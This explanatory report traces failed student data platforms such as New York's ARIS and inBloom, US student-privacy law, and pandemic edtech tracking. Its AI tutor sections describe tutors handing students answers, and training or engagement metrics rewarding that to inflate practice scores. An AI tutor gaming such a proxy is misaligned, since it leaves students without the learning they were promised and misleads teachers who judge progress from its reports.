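# What failed student data platforms teach about overseeing AI tutors in schools

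## Student data platforms, AI tutors and what they are built to maximise

A student data platform gathers student records from several sources and makes them available to schools, software companies or officials. School systems have built or bought such platforms since 2007. One of them, inBloom, was a $100 million database that collapsed in 2014 amid public opposition. More recently, schools have begun to use AI tutors, which teach students through conversation and are built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of their own). AI tutors need some student data to work and generate much more, so the disputes about platforms apply to them too. They also raise the question of what their makers have tuned them to increase, which hardly arose with databases.

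### The records a school holds

Most of a school's data sits in its student information system. SDLA's *Student Information Systems*, a guide for people who manage school data, defines this as the authoritative operational record for enrolment, demographics, attendance, courses, schedules, grades and programs. Some states specify what the system must cover. Arkansas Department of Education's *Project Overview* requires every district to run an automated system for daily attendance, report cards, permanent records, special education, health and discipline. The same system also handles payroll and purchasing.

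Schools usually share some of this data with vendors, the companies and non-profits that supply them with software or data services. Most of these services need to access or store student data, according to Student Privacy Compass' *The EdTech Service Provider's Guide to Student Privacy* (2025). A district often starts by sending names and contact details so that the vendor can open accounts. Students then generate more data by using the software. The Privacy Technical Assistance Center, which the US Department of Education set up to advise schools, lists examples in *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2014): the date and time of each task, the number of attempts and how long the mouse hovered over an item, which may indicate indecision. An AI tutor adds the conversation itself, including every wrong step in the student's own words and anything else the student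 types.

The vendor may in turn rent servers from one company and buy usage analytics from another, and a firm that sells an AI tutor often passes students' messages to a language model run by a different firm. Parents can rarely see this chain of suppliers. One district that publishes its software list, Northampton in Massachusetts, had 373 entries in its database, at least one of them marked "not approved", according to a critic's essay republished by the National Education Policy Center (2025). The essay also cites a finding by the research group Internet Safety Labs that 96% of educational technology products share children's personal information with third parties. Those third parties can be server companies as well as advertisers, so the finding does not prove the essay's claim that 96% of products profit from data.

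The standard remedy for long chains is data minimisation, which means collecting and passing on only the data that a task needs. An algebra tutor needs a login and a rough record of what the student has covered. It does not need immunisation records, but a sample vendor privacy policy reproduced in the same essay lists them alongside allergies, treatment providers and conduct data.

### What FERPA allows and forbids

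The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a US federal law passed in 1974, limits how schools that receive money from the Department of Education may disclose students' education records. An education record is one that relates directly to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that marks on papers that classmates grade for each other are not education records before the teacher enters them in the gradebook. A tutoring transcript that a vendor stores under a student's name on the school's behalf seems to fit the definition. Courts rarely settle such questions because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026) explains, parents and students cannot sue a school for breaking the law.

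Parents may inspect their child's records, and the school must comply within 45 days. They may also ask the school to correct a record and demand a hearing if it refuses. Schools must generally get a parent's signed consent before disclosing identifiable information, and the consent must specify the records, the purpose and the recipient. These rights pass to the student at 18.

For software, schools mostly bypass consent through the school-official exception, the rule that lets a school share records with a contractor without asking parents, under conditions. The original idea was that a teacher should be able to read a pupil's file without a permission slip. The Department of Education wrote contractors into the regulation in December 2008; the notice in Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) describes the change as covering outside parties to whom a school has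 outsourced "institutional services or functions". The conditions are these:

1. The vendor performs a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees.
2. The vendor meets the criteria for a "school official" with a "legitimate educational interest" that the school sets out in its yearly notice to parents.
3. The school has direct control over how the vendor uses and maintains the records.
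4. The vendor uses the records only for the purpose for which the school disclosed them, and passes them on only where the school and FERPA both permit it.

The "direct control" requirement is less strict than it sounds. The Privacy Technical Assistance Center noted in 2014 that the regulations require no written agreement under this exception. A signed contract will usually establish control, and sometimes the vendor's own terms of service are enough. The Congressional Research Service still gave this as the Department's position in June 2026. By contrast, under the regulations in U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA*, a school that shares identifiable records for a study must sign an agreement that specifies the study's purpose, scope and duration and the date by which the data must be destroyed. The school must also log most disclosures so that parents can see who received the file, but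 disclosures to school officials are exempt. A parent who asks for the log may therefore find the university that ran a study but not the company whose software their child uses every day.

The limits on use are stronger. A vendor may not sell a student roster or target advertisements at individual students based on their records. In one example from the guidance, a company that runs cafeteria accounts cannot use a child's lunch purchases to advertise food to that child. But these limits cover only information that identifies someone. In another example, an online tutoring program records time spent online, success rates and keystrokes. If the vendor removes everything that could identify a student, including the school and most geographic detail, it may use the rest to develop new products, unless its agreement with the district says otherwise. The critic's essay objects that companies with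 this much data can often reverse such anonymisation. The regulation addresses this risk by requiring a "reasonable determination" that nobody could identify the student in light of other available information, but the party that releases the data makes that determination.

The Department of Education handles enforcement. It investigates complaints and seeks voluntary compliance before it can withhold federal money from the school. If a vendor has improperly passed on records, the school that supplied them must deny the vendor access to such records for at least five years.

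### What COPPA adds

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is the US federal law on collecting personal data online from children under 13. Its duties fall on companies, not school staff, as the student-privacy consultant Linnette Attai stressed in a webinar reported by K-12 Dive.

COPPA covers online services aimed at children under 13 and those that know they are collecting data from them. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the operator must notify parents and obtain verifiable consent before it collects any data, let them review and delete what it holds, and keep the data secure. It must also practise data minimisation, which means it may not require a child to give more information than an activity reasonably needs. Schools often give consent in place of parents. The Federal Trade Commission lets a company presume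 that a school's authorisation stands in for the parent's, but only where the company collects the data for an educational purpose "and for no other commercial purpose". Once a student turns 13, COPPA no longer applies, but FERPA still does.

Neither law sets any condition on how well the software teaches, so a vendor can comply fully with both even if its students learn nothing. FERPA "only addresses to whom and under what conditions" a school may disclose records, according to *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. Its requirement of a "legitimate educational interest" means only that the official needs the record to do the job, and a tutor needs the class list whether it teaches well or badly.

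### A database, a scoring model and a tutor

How much that gap matters depends on what the software does. A database stores records and shows them to people. It fails when the records are wrong, the wrong people see them, or nobody uses them. FERPA and COPPA address the first two failures reasonably directly.

A scoring model uses student records to compute something new, usually a risk score that estimates how likely a student is to fail or drop out. The score can mislead even if every record behind it is accurate and secure, because the pattern it relies on may not hold for that student. FERPA gives parents a procedure for correcting inaccurate or misleading records, and a parent could try to use it to challenge a score. But the school can't look up the correct probability of dropping out the way it can look up a birth date.

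An AI tutor acts on the student directly, many times an hour, often with no adult reading along. Its characteristic failure is answer handover, which means giving the student the solution, or so much of it that nothing is left to do. The student then misses the exercise, even though no data has leaked and no score is wrong. The risk differs between products. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a brief from the National Student Support Accelerator at Stanford University, separates general-purpose chatbots, which often work as "answer engines", from tools designed to guide students step by step and tools that advise a human tutor. With the last kind, the model's suggestions reach the student only through a person.

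### Targets and proxies

An optimisation target is the quantity that a system, or the company behind it, is trained, tuned or paid to increase. Ideally, an AI tutor's target would be learning. Nobody can observe learning directly, so developers and schools use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. Practice scores are the obvious proxy because the software already records them.

The following numbers are invented. Two classmates study the same topic, Ana with an AI tutor and Ben without one. Each works through ten practice problems and later takes an unaided test, one without the AI tutor, to measure what they have learned.

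| | Practice | Unaided test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana (with the tutor) | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Ben (without it) | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Ana solved three more practice problems than Ben but two fewer on the test, so a teacher who sees only the practice report would worry about the wrong child. The most likely explanation is that the tutor did part of Ana's practice work, so her practice score of nine includes the tutor's help, while her test score of four shows what she can do alone.

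The test has to use new problems that need the same method as the ones practised (a near-transfer test), since Ana might otherwise remember answers she never understood. Two students' scores are also not enough to establish that the tutor did harm, because Ana may have started far behind Ben and might have scored two without it. To find out, a school would have to compare large groups of similar students, preferably assigned at random. The pattern is still a concern, as the National Student Support Accelerator describes the long-term educational effects of AI as mixed once students lose access to the tool.

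### Who sets the target

Different people choose a tutor's target at three levels, and they need not choose the same one.

The model's developers set the first target during training, when they adjust the model so that its replies earn a higher score, called the reward. If the reward counts correct answers during the session, Ana's session scores nine, and training reinforces whatever the tutor did to get that score, including giving her the answers. Developers can instead reward how well a learner does alone afterwards. Because real students are slow and expensive to recruit, developers often use a simulated student, a language model that plays the learner while a tutor is trained or tested.

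The company sets the second level when it decides which figures its product team should raise. The critic's essay contends that educational technology companies judge success by "time on device", but it cites no company documents. Counting minutes is still reasonable because it helps measure dosage, which is how much time students spend with a tutor or program compared with the amount linked to learning gains. For tutoring during the school day, the Stanford brief puts that amount at three or more sessions and 90 minutes a week for at least ten weeks, and it argues that AI-led tutoring needs a similar threshold. A rise in minutes may therefore mean that students are getting enough teaching, or only that the product has become harder to stop using. Suppose a company tests two versions of its tutor, and some students log off when the first refuses to give answers but stay when the second provides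 them after a repeated request. A team that chooses by minutes will release the second version, even if the model's developers had trained it to withhold answers. The US Federal Trade Commission came close to regulating this level when it proposed requiring separate parental consent for using children's data to maximise engagement, but it dropped the proposal from its 2025 rule, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule*.

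The school district sets the third level in its contract, often without thinking of it as a target. The essay describes licensing deals worth millions of dollars, with cheap or free first years and later increases; one large district's technology director reported rises of 3–5% a year. Under a flat licence, the vendor earns the same whether Ana scores four on the test or nine, and its income depends on renewal. Paying per active student would make logins the target. Paying for practice gains would earn the vendor the most from sessions like Ana's, even though it seems closer to paying for learning. Paying for unaided test results would avoid that problem, but the district would have to run the tests itself or accept the vendor's figures.

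## 2007 to 2014: New York's ARIS and the collapse of inBloom

In January 2007 New York City signed an $81 million contract with IBM for a student data platform, without first deciding how to tell whether it helped students. The Achievement Reporting and Innovation System, or ARIS, went live in October 2008. IBM and Wireless Generation, an educational software company, built it to pull attendance, grades and test results from the city's older databases and show them in one place to teachers, principals and parents. A feature called ARIS Connect let teachers across the city discuss problems and share lesson plans. Joel Klein, then the schools chancellor, promised that teachers would be able to tailor lessons to what each student did and did not know.

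In January 2012 the city comptroller, John Liu, published an audit of ARIS (New York City Comptroller, *Audit Report*, 2012). His auditors had asked the Department of Education how it measured the system's effect on student performance. Eight months later the department supplied a measure for one of the system's four stated goals: the share of principals who called ARIS helpful in a survey. That share had fallen from 81% in spring 2009 to 62% in spring 2011. The auditors also noticed that 65% of principals, answering the same questions, had called the city's school progress reports helpful, though those reports contain no information about individual students.

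Few teachers used ARIS much. Over 64 working days in spring 2011, fewer than half of teaching staff opened it, and those who did opened it about nine times each. The department replied that the number of staff using ARIS in a year had risen by 90% since 2008. But most of that growth came from central-office and support staff, and the number of users inside schools grew by less than 1% in the last year. Many teachers preferred commercial programs their schools had bought. ARIS showed attendance twice a day, for instance, while the rival programs showed it for every lesson.

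The auditors also surveyed teachers and principals, and only a third of those who replied said the student information in ARIS was always up to date. This is weak evidence because just 379 of 25,515 people replied. The auditors argued that a few hundred answers can represent a population of almost any size, but that is true only if the people who reply resemble those who don't. The login records are better evidence, although the department's usage reports also had gaps.

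Chalkbeat (2012) reported that Shael Polakow-Suransky, the department's chief academic officer, objected that the auditors had misread the goal, since nobody believed ARIS alone could raise achievement. Other officials told the auditors that nobody can tie a change in achievement to a single program. That seems too pessimistic, because the city could have opened ARIS to some schools a year before others and compared their results, which is hard to do once every school has it.

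The auditors did find adequate controls against unauthorised access, so ARIS did not fail over privacy. By July 2012 the state was planning a nearly identical, federally funded portal, as Colvin and Zimmer (2012) reported in *City's $80M Student Data System To Be Replaced by State Portal*. The city dropped ARIS in late 2014, when the Brooklyn Eagle (2014) put its cost at $95 million.

### What inBloom inherited

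The new state portal was to draw its data from inBloom, and several of the people behind inBloom had worked on ARIS or written about it. Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan (2017) traced these links in *The Legacy of inBloom*, a case study for the research institute Data & Society based on interviews with 18 people involved. Sharren Bates, who led the ARIS project for the city, became inBloom's chief product officer. Stacey Childress, who published a 2007 Harvard case study that described ARIS as a key to accountability, later oversaw inBloom's development at the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation.

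Wireless Generation contributed the design. In 2010 it proposed a layer of software beneath all of a school's applications that would hold student data, lessons, test questions and a map of how students progress through a subject. Its executives had already argued in a 2008 paper that school districts should buy software in consortia, because few companies can afford to sell to thousands of districts one at a time. The new project would centralise records for several states, as ARIS had for one city.

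The Gates Foundation gave $83.3 million in 2011, and money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York brought the total to $100 million. The project began as the Shared Learning Collaborative and became a non-profit company called inBloom in February 2013. Race to the Top, a federal grant programme, encouraged it to work with whole states by offering them $4.35 billion, partly for data systems. Bates told Bulger and colleagues that without those grants she would not have tried to work with states and districts together.

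### How inBloom worked

Most districts kept their records in many programs that could not exchange data. In The Hechinger Report's *Big data and schools*, inBloom's chief executive, Iwan Streichenberger, described a Massachusetts district where teachers had to log in to 20 different places to see assessment results. Herold (2014) reported in *InBloom's Collapse Shines Spotlight on Data-Sharing Challenges* that when a district bought new software, its staff often had to download student records by hand, rearrange them in spreadsheets and upload them to the vendor, which could take weeks.

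inBloom's answer was one central data store with a standard connection for applications. Suppose a district bought a maths program:

1. The district or its state copied student records into inBloom's store, which ran on servers rented from Amazon, and converted them to a common format.
2. The district signed a contract with the maths company that specified which fields the company could see.
3. The district authorised inBloom to release those fields.
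4. The maths program requested them through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to ask another for data.

The next vendor could use the same interface, so the district would not have to build a new connection. Teachers' dashboards would read from the same data store. inBloom told The Hechinger Report, for *Privacy, big data and education*, that companies still developing products got access only to a "sandbox" of invented students. It described itself as a middleman, since districts had always been free to send the same records directly to the maths company.

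A district could choose which vendors saw its records, but in New York the state decided whether the records went into the store.

inBloom also published its source code, so in principle any district could have run the software on its own machines. FunnyMonkey's *Follow Up Thoughts On inBloom Panel at Privacy Academy and CSA Congress*, a post on an independent blog about school technology, argues that the company neglected this option and should have put it at the centre of its plans. Some districts had asked for it. James Peterson, the technology chief of the Bloomington district in Illinois, told Bulger and colleagues that he had urged inBloom to help districts run their own copies. He recalled the answer as "We're not going to have 50 instances of inBloom around the country." A single store made it easier to compare students across districts and states, which supporters saw as a large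 part of its value. But it also meant that anyone who wanted the common interface had to hand over the records, and when Jefferson County in Colorado later gave up on inBloom, an official there named the use of outside servers as one of the concerns, as EdWeek Market Brief's *Student Privacy Concerns Prompt Colo. District to Dump inBloom* (2013) reported.

### What it could hold and what it held

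Opponents often said that inBloom collected 400 pieces of information on each child. The figure comes from a page for developers on inBloom's own website, which listed more than 400 variables, according to LaFave (2016), whose dissertation *The Logic of Mining Student Data* is a case study of the company. The number is right as a measure of capacity, but it does not show how many fields any district filled in. Verdict's *Who Is Looking at Your Kids' School Data?* (2013) said more exactly that administrators could "choose to fill in" more than 400 fields.

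The list came from an existing data standard for schools that inBloom had adopted. FunnyMonkey complains that inBloom never explained the difference between the fields a standard supports and those it requires. Some of the most quoted items were options within a field, such as "Father's significant other", which was one of the possible entries for a family relationship.

inBloom's data model had room for alarming details about students and their families. FunnyMonkey's *Additional Questions About How inBloom, Schools, Districts, and States Store Data* reports on an hour spent examining the model. It had places to record how a person had proved their identity (a family Bible was among the accepted documents), whether staff had physically restrained a student and whether a parent had refused a test. It also listed "immigrant" and "single mother" as student characteristics. FunnyMonkey warned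 that someone with access could use the identity entries to screen for immigration status, or compile a list of parents who kept their children out of tests. Verdict found labels for students such as "perpetrator", "victim" and "principal's watch list".

inBloom's handling of Social Security numbers shows how much its rules, its statements and its practice could differ. Its published rules prohibited the numbers unless the company and the state or district agreed to an exception. Its spokesperson told The Hechinger Report that she knew of no district that used them. In April 2013 Louisiana pulled out after parents protested reports that the state was sending the numbers to inBloom. Bulger and colleagues call the reports conflicting. But Streichenberger wrote to the other states that the pause would help Louisiana move from Social Security numbers to random identifiers, which comes close to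 admitting that the state had sent them.

In April 2013, a New York City official told a public meeting that much confidential student data was already in inBloom's data store. That November, the state education commissioner, John King, testified that the state had uploaded a large amount of data without students' names so that inBloom could test its system. He and his deputy, Ken Wagner, avoided saying which fields the data included. Both accounts could be true, since a record without a name can still contain confidential details.

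Opponents alleged much more than this. Diane Ravitch, an education historian who had served in two presidential administrations, was one of inBloom's best-known critics. *Is inBloom Engaged in Identity Theft?* (Ravitch, 2013) quotes a parent who expected her children's records "to be bought and sold around the world". There is no good evidence that any records were sold, and even the detailed timeline compiled by inBloom's leading opponent, discussed below, lists neither a sale nor a breach. The parent's concern about profit had more support, because inBloom's launch announcement quoted many vendors that planned to build products on the data.

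### From nine states to none

In January 2013 the project listed nine partner states with more than 11 million students, their total enrollment. By February, only five of the states had chosen districts for a pilot. Three of the nine later told Reuters that they had never committed to taking part.

The campaign against inBloom began in New York. Leonie Haimson, who runs the parent advocacy group Class Size Matters there, had already criticised ARIS. Her timeline, Haimson (2016), is a partisan account, but it quotes state emails she obtained through a freedom-of-information request. She began writing about inBloom in 2011, and in January 2013 her group sent a fact sheet to parents in all nine states. On 4 March inBloom began its public launch at an education conference in Austin, Texas, where Bill Gates was to be the keynote speaker. Reuters published the first national news story about parents'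 objections that day, and hundreds of New York parents began sending letters refusing consent.

| State | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Louisiana | Withdrew its student data in April 2013 |
| Georgia, Kentucky, Delaware | Told Reuters in May 2013 that they had never committed |
| North Carolina | Lost its only pilot district, Guilford County, in August 2013 |
| Colorado | Lost its pilot district, Jefferson County, in November 2013, after opponents of inBloom won a school board election |
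| Illinois | Kept its own system separate and then withdrew, in late November 2013 |
| Massachusetts | Was still "evaluating" inBloom in November 2013 |
| New York | Banned the arrangement by law in March 2014 |

Bulger and colleagues list Illinois, Massachusetts and New York as the three states still in inBloom in November 2013. Haimson writes that only New York remained at the end of that month.

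New York was more deeply committed to inBloom than the other participants were. It had a service agreement with inBloom, and its contracts for dashboards and a statewide portal required vendors to build systems that worked with inBloom's central data store. It also tied districts' Race to the Top money to participation. In the autumn of 2013, about 40 districts asked to leave anyway, and many returned their grants. State officials told them they could refuse the dashboards but inBloom would still receive their students' data. In December the state's school boards association published a survey in which 75% of board members opposed sending personal data to inBloom and 78% wanted parents to have the right to opt out.

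Political opposition to the project grew at about the same time. New York City, which had 1.1 million of the state's 2.7 million students, elected Bill de Blasio mayor that November after he had promised to stop the project. The city's main teachers' union asked the state to end the contract, and 50 Democrats in the state Assembly signed a letter against sharing the data. Twelve parents sued, arguing that the plan broke privacy and consent laws, as Kamisar (2013) reported in *New York Parents Sue to Block inBloom Program*. A judge dismissed the case in February 2014.

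The legislature stopped the data sharing after the court had declined to. On 5 March the Assembly voted 117 to 10 to let parents opt out of having their children's information shared with vendors. On 31 March lawmakers approved a state budget that barred the education department from giving student data to any "shared learning infrastructure service provider", defined as a company that stores the data in order to share it with a dashboard provider. Only inBloom fitted the description closely. Two days later the department said it had told inBloom to delete the data it held. On 21 April Streichenberger announced that inBloom would close, and wrote that winning public acceptance would take more time and money than anyone could have foreseen.

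### Why it collapsed

Bulger and colleagues attribute inBloom's collapse mainly to poor communication. They argue that inBloom never explained its benefits or won over the people it needed, and that the public had little tolerance for risk. Many of their interviewees agreed. Jeff Alderson, who designed the technical side of New York's implementation, said inBloom's representatives kept giving technical answers to emotional questions. The timing was also bad. Edward Snowden's revelations about US government surveillance appeared in the summer of 2013, and the retailer Target lost the data of about 70 million customers later that year.

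But inBloom had few benefits to communicate. Tom Dunn, who had to promote it for New York's education department, recalled asking in meetings what it did and never getting an example he could give to a teacher or parent. As evidence for personalised learning, the project's early website cited one study, by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, which found that students tutored in small groups learned much more than students in a class of 30. That study may justify hiring tutors, but it gives little reason to expect gains from a database. Supporters could point only to what the data might one day make possible, which did little to counter a specific fear about a child's discipline file.

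Jefferson County is the best test of the theory that inBloom failed because of poor communication, because the district's staff did most of what inBloom failed to do. They made videos, trained teachers and had union officers speak in favour at board meetings, and in September 2013 the superintendent let parents opt out. The district still dropped inBloom two months later. Other issues make the result harder to interpret, including anger over a proposed tax increase, and the superintendent, Cynthia Stevenson, said afterwards that she should have spent a year on community meetings before starting. Even so, the case suggests that good explanations were not enough.

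Another explanation is distrust of the people involved. The Gates Foundation had also paid for unpopular changes to curriculum and testing. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp had bought 90% of Wireless Generation in 2010, hired Klein to run its education business and then been caught up in a scandal over phone hacking by its British newspapers. Rob Curtin, a Microsoft executive, told Bulger and colleagues that opponents had wrongly portrayed inBloom, a non-profit, as a front for corporations that wanted to mine student data. He was probably right about its legal form and purpose. But parents had little way of checking, and inBloom did not help by declining to testify at city council and state Assembly hearings in autumn 2013.

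Clever, a rival start-up founded in 2012, also connected schools' records to vendors' software. It had reached 10,000 schools "with no public outcry" when KQED's *What Will Happen to Big Data in Education?* appeared, and 20,000 by May 2014. So sharing data with vendors was not enough by itself to provoke a revolt. But unlike inBloom, Clever did not store the data, passed on only class rosters, and grew school by school without a famous funder. We cannot tell from its success which of these differences mattered most, and parents may not have heard of it.

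inBloom could not have grown that way because of how its sponsors had designed it. Streichenberger said that he would have preferred to start with a small product and expand it, but the project had already promised states a secure system on a tight schedule. Bates defended the scale on the grounds that vendors would not connect to a half-built utility. Michael Horn, a member of inBloom's board, disagreed with that strategy in Education Next's *inBloom's Collapse Offers Lessons For Innovation In Education*. He argued that the large upfront investment created high running costs, so inBloom needed many paying customers quickly, but districts buy slowly and few of them had an urgent need for it. The price was also uncertain: the company's representatives quoted anything from $2 to $5 per student.

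The established companies that ran schools' student information systems also had reason to resist inBloom, because they controlled access to the records and inBloom would have come between them and their customers. One technical expert told Bulger and colleagues that the project was "already dying" because vendors did not support it. The lack of support might well have killed inBloom eventually, but it did not cause the collapse in New York, where the state's contracts required vendors to cooperate.

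Of all these explanations, the lack of choice best fits events in New York. The Assembly first passed a right to opt out, and it banned the arrangement only after officials had insisted for a year that no district or parent could refuse. LaFave reaches a related conclusion, that inBloom's managers treated education like any other market and did not see that they also had to answer to a community.

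### Was it safer than what schools already had?

Defenders of inBloom say the public destroyed a system more secure than the ones it left in place. Bates pointed out that districts had kept the same records in unlocked filing cabinets or emailed them as spreadsheets, and said inBloom was "many times more secure", according to Education Week's *Startups Seek to Integrate With inBloom* (2013). Horn and Curtin made similar claims. All three had reasons to favour the project, since Bates ran the product, Horn sat on the board and Curtin worked for the company Gates had founded.

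FunnyMonkey's *Student Privacy, Data Collection, inBloom, and Having an Informed Conversation*, a more independent source that is also critical of inBloom, supports part of their case. It describes small districts where one overworked technician handles security and the superintendent's password is his dog's name, and it predicted that stopping inBloom would do nothing to stop leaks from districts. inBloom therefore quite plausibly protected any given record better than the average district did. But one successful attack on a central store could expose students in several states, whereas a thief with a superintendent's password gets the records of one district. Supporters rarely addressed this trade-off. Better security also doesn't resolve the objection of parents who don't want the company to have the record at all.

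In Herold (2017), *New Autopsy of inBloom Re-ignites Old Debates About Sharing Student Data*, Haimson criticized the Data & Society study on similar lines. She said the researchers had assumed that inBloom was revolutionary, secure and transparent, and so inevitably found the parents irrational. She also objected that they quoted people who compared the opposition to the anti-vaccination movement, and said she wanted evidence of better learning before schools shared data on such a scale. Monica Bulger, the study's lead author, replied that "Not understanding something is not a reason for not allowing it to happen", and that it was fair to check whether people's fears were accurate.

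Haimson's complaint has some merit. She was the only campaign organiser among the 18 people interviewed, and most of the others had worked for inBloom, its funders, its vendors or the school systems that wanted it. The authors disclosed that Data & Society received money from Microsoft and had earlier received some from the Gates Foundation, and that one of them had worked for a company with a $31 million contract on New York's portal. The study is therefore a weaker guide to how reasonable the parents were, but this doesn't make the interviews unreliable about what happened inside the project, and they include some of the most damaging testimony about it.

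### The missing safeguards

Neither project set a measure of benefit before launch that officials could have used to decide to stop. The auditors could at least tell from ARIS's login records that teachers were not using it. inBloom closed before it had enough users to measure usage.

inBloom also lacked an independent check on security that the public could read. King seems to have seen the need. In April 2013 he asked the Gates Foundation for a letter from four or five independent privacy experts, and Wagner asked for statements from people whom inBloom did not pay. According to Haimson, no such letter ever came. What the state got was a statement from a lawyer on inBloom's payroll and another from a consultant paid by the Gates Foundation, who had been reviewing the security documents for four weeks.

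Parents had no say in how inBloom was run. In March 2013 Haimson and others asked Michele Cahill of the Carnegie Corporation, who led the planning of the company's long-term governance, to appoint at least one parent to its board. Cahill refused. FERPA did not help parents either. Its school-official exception meant inBloom's lawyers could truthfully call the plan legal while parents complained that nobody had asked them. Jefferson County's opt-out came seven months after the launch, and New York never offered one.

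inBloom said it would store whatever data states and districts considered relevant to education, which left the officials filling the database to decide how much to limit it. The company would have had far less to defend if it had stored only a roster and recent test scores. It also promised families no remedy if something went wrong. In its privacy policy, inBloom said it "cannot guarantee the security of the information stored". That is true of any database, but when Norman Siegel, a civil liberties lawyer who advised the parents, asked what a family could do after a leak, he got no good answer. A bill introduced in the Assembly in March 2013 would have made vendors compensate the state for breaches.

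Districts had no reliable way to withdraw their students' data. New York's agreement with inBloom allowed a district that no longer wanted the system to ask for the data to be deleted. In October 2013 David Gamberg, the superintendent of Southold on Long Island, quoted that clause in a letter to inBloom and demanded deletion. According to Haimson, inBloom never replied, and the data stayed until the legislature forced the state to act for all districts. After inBloom closed, other vendors still held much the same records under contracts that few parents had read, and state legislators targeted those vendors with more than 400 privacy bills.

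## 2013 to 2025: Privacy laws, data breaches and regulators' orders

inBloom was only one of many companies that held student records. In December 2013, four months before it announced its closure, researchers at Fordham Law School published a study of the contracts that school districts had signed with such companies. Reidenberg, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Privacy and Cloud Computing in Public Schools*, looked at cloud services, by which they meant any computing that sent student information to an outside company over the internet. They picked 54 districts, six from each of the nine census divisions of the United States, with equal numbers of large, medium and small ones. They then used state public-records laws to ask each district for its contracts, its notices to parents and its rules for staff.

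By the cut-off date in August 2013, 31 of the 54 districts had ignored the request, asked for more time or missed the deadline. Four others replied that they sent no student data to outside companies, but the websites of three of them had links to services such as Gmail. The researchers dropped those three and analysed the remaining 20 districts.

Nineteen of the 20 districts used cloud services, but only a quarter of the 20 told parents. Fewer than 25% of the agreements with vendors specified why the district was disclosing student information, and fewer than 7% restricted the vendor from selling that information or using it for marketing. Many let the vendor change the terms without notice.

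These percentages are rough. Districts that answer a records request on time probably keep better files than those that don't, so practice elsewhere may have been worse. But the researchers scored a protection as absent if they could not find it in the documents, and many contracts arrived incomplete, so some vendors may have accepted limits that the researchers did not count. Microsoft, which sells cloud services to schools, partly funded the study with a gift. FERPA barred vendors from selling identifiable records even when the contract did not, but a district without written limits would have found it hard to show "direct control".

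The study also compares inBloom with PowerSchool, a student information system that the publisher Pearson then owned. PowerSchool reportedly already held data on 12 million students in all 50 states, more than inBloom's nine partner states had between them.

### Two state laws and a pledge

More than 400 student-privacy bills followed inBloom's collapse, and two that became law in 2014 show the main approaches. California regulated the companies directly, and New York worked mostly through school districts and their contracts.

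California's law is the Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, or SOPIPA. It covers the operator of a website or app who knows that schools are its main users and who designed and marketed it for them, according to the enacted text in California Legislature's *Student Online Personal Information Protection Act*. Since January 2016, such an operator may not:

- show students targeted advertising on its own service, or use information from that service to target advertising anywhere else
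- build a profile of a student, except for school purposes
- sell a student's information
- disclose that information, apart from exceptions that the law lists.

The operator has these duties even without a school contract, which matters because teachers often sign their classes up for free apps on their own. But the law doesn't cover products for a general audience, even when students reach them through a school product, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Targeted Advertising and SOPIPA* (2016) explains. The law would therefore cover an AI tutor built and sold for schools, but probably not a general-purpose chatbot that students use for the same homework.

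New York's Education Law 2-d came in the same state budget that banned the inBloom arrangement. The law, published by the New York State Senate as *Unauthorized release of personally identifiable information*, forbids selling identifiable student data or using it for marketing. Districts may not report students' medical, criminal, juvenile delinquency or biometric records to the state unless another law requires it. A vendor may use records only for the purposes in its contract, must encrypt them and must report any leak. A vendor that fails to report a leak promptly faces a penalty of $5,000 or up to $10 per person affected, whichever is greater, subject to a cap. After a leak, the state's chief privacy officer can also bar the vendor responsible from receiving student records for up to five years.

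Each contract must come with a plain-language statement for parents that explains what the vendor will use the data for, how it will hold its subcontractors to the rules, where it will store the data and what will happen to the data when the contract ends. Parents and superintendents had asked about these things with inBloom without getting clear answers. The law does not give parents the right to keep their child's records away from a vendor that the district has chosen, which they had campaigned for.

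In 2014, the Future of Privacy Forum and a trade group, the Software and Information Industry Association, launched a voluntary alternative called the Student Privacy Pledge. It contained about a dozen commitments, and nearly 500 companies eventually signed it. A company that signed the pledge and then broke it risked action by the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general for deceiving its customers. Ferrari (2021), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that loopholes in the pledge gave schools and parents false assurance.

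The Future of Privacy Forum retired the pledge on 25 April 2025. Its *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025) gives as the main reason that the law had caught up, since more than 40 states had passed student-privacy laws that apply to vendors whether or not they signed. That is a fair point about what the rules require, but it doesn't show whether companies followed them. Two of the pledge's signatories, Illuminate Education and PowerSchool, had by then suffered very large data breaches.

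### Tracking during the pandemic

When schools closed in 2020, governments around the world told children to use particular websites and apps. Human Rights Watch's *How Dare They Peep into My Private Life?* (2022) is the largest test of what those products did with children's data. The organisation started with 68 of the world's most populous countries and found 49 that had included online learning in their plans for school closures. It then collected the 163 products that those countries' education ministries had endorsed. According to Human Rights Watch's *Explore the data*, 39 were apps, 90 were websites and 34 were both.

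Between March and August 2021, the researchers checked each product for tracking technology, identified the companies that received children's data from it, and compared the results with its privacy policy. They judged that 145 of the 163 products (89%) had data practices that put children's rights at risk, undermined them or infringed them. Those 145 products sent children's data to 196 other companies, or gave them access to it, and most of these companies were in advertising technology. Of the 42 governments that had built their own products, 39 had at least one with such practices. Morocco was the only one of the 49 countries that had not endorsed any product with such practices.

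The 89% includes products that could monitor children as well as products that the researchers saw sending data, so it is not the share that tracked children for advertisers. It also reflects only the time of testing, since a company can add or remove trackers at any time. Several companies replied that the pages where children worked had no trackers, and that the trackers were on neighbouring pages, such as the login page. This is a weak defence, because a child has to use the login page to reach the lesson. Advertising companies said they hadn't known that the data came from children and that their clients were responsible for not sending it. Human Rights Watch drew no conclusion about motives.

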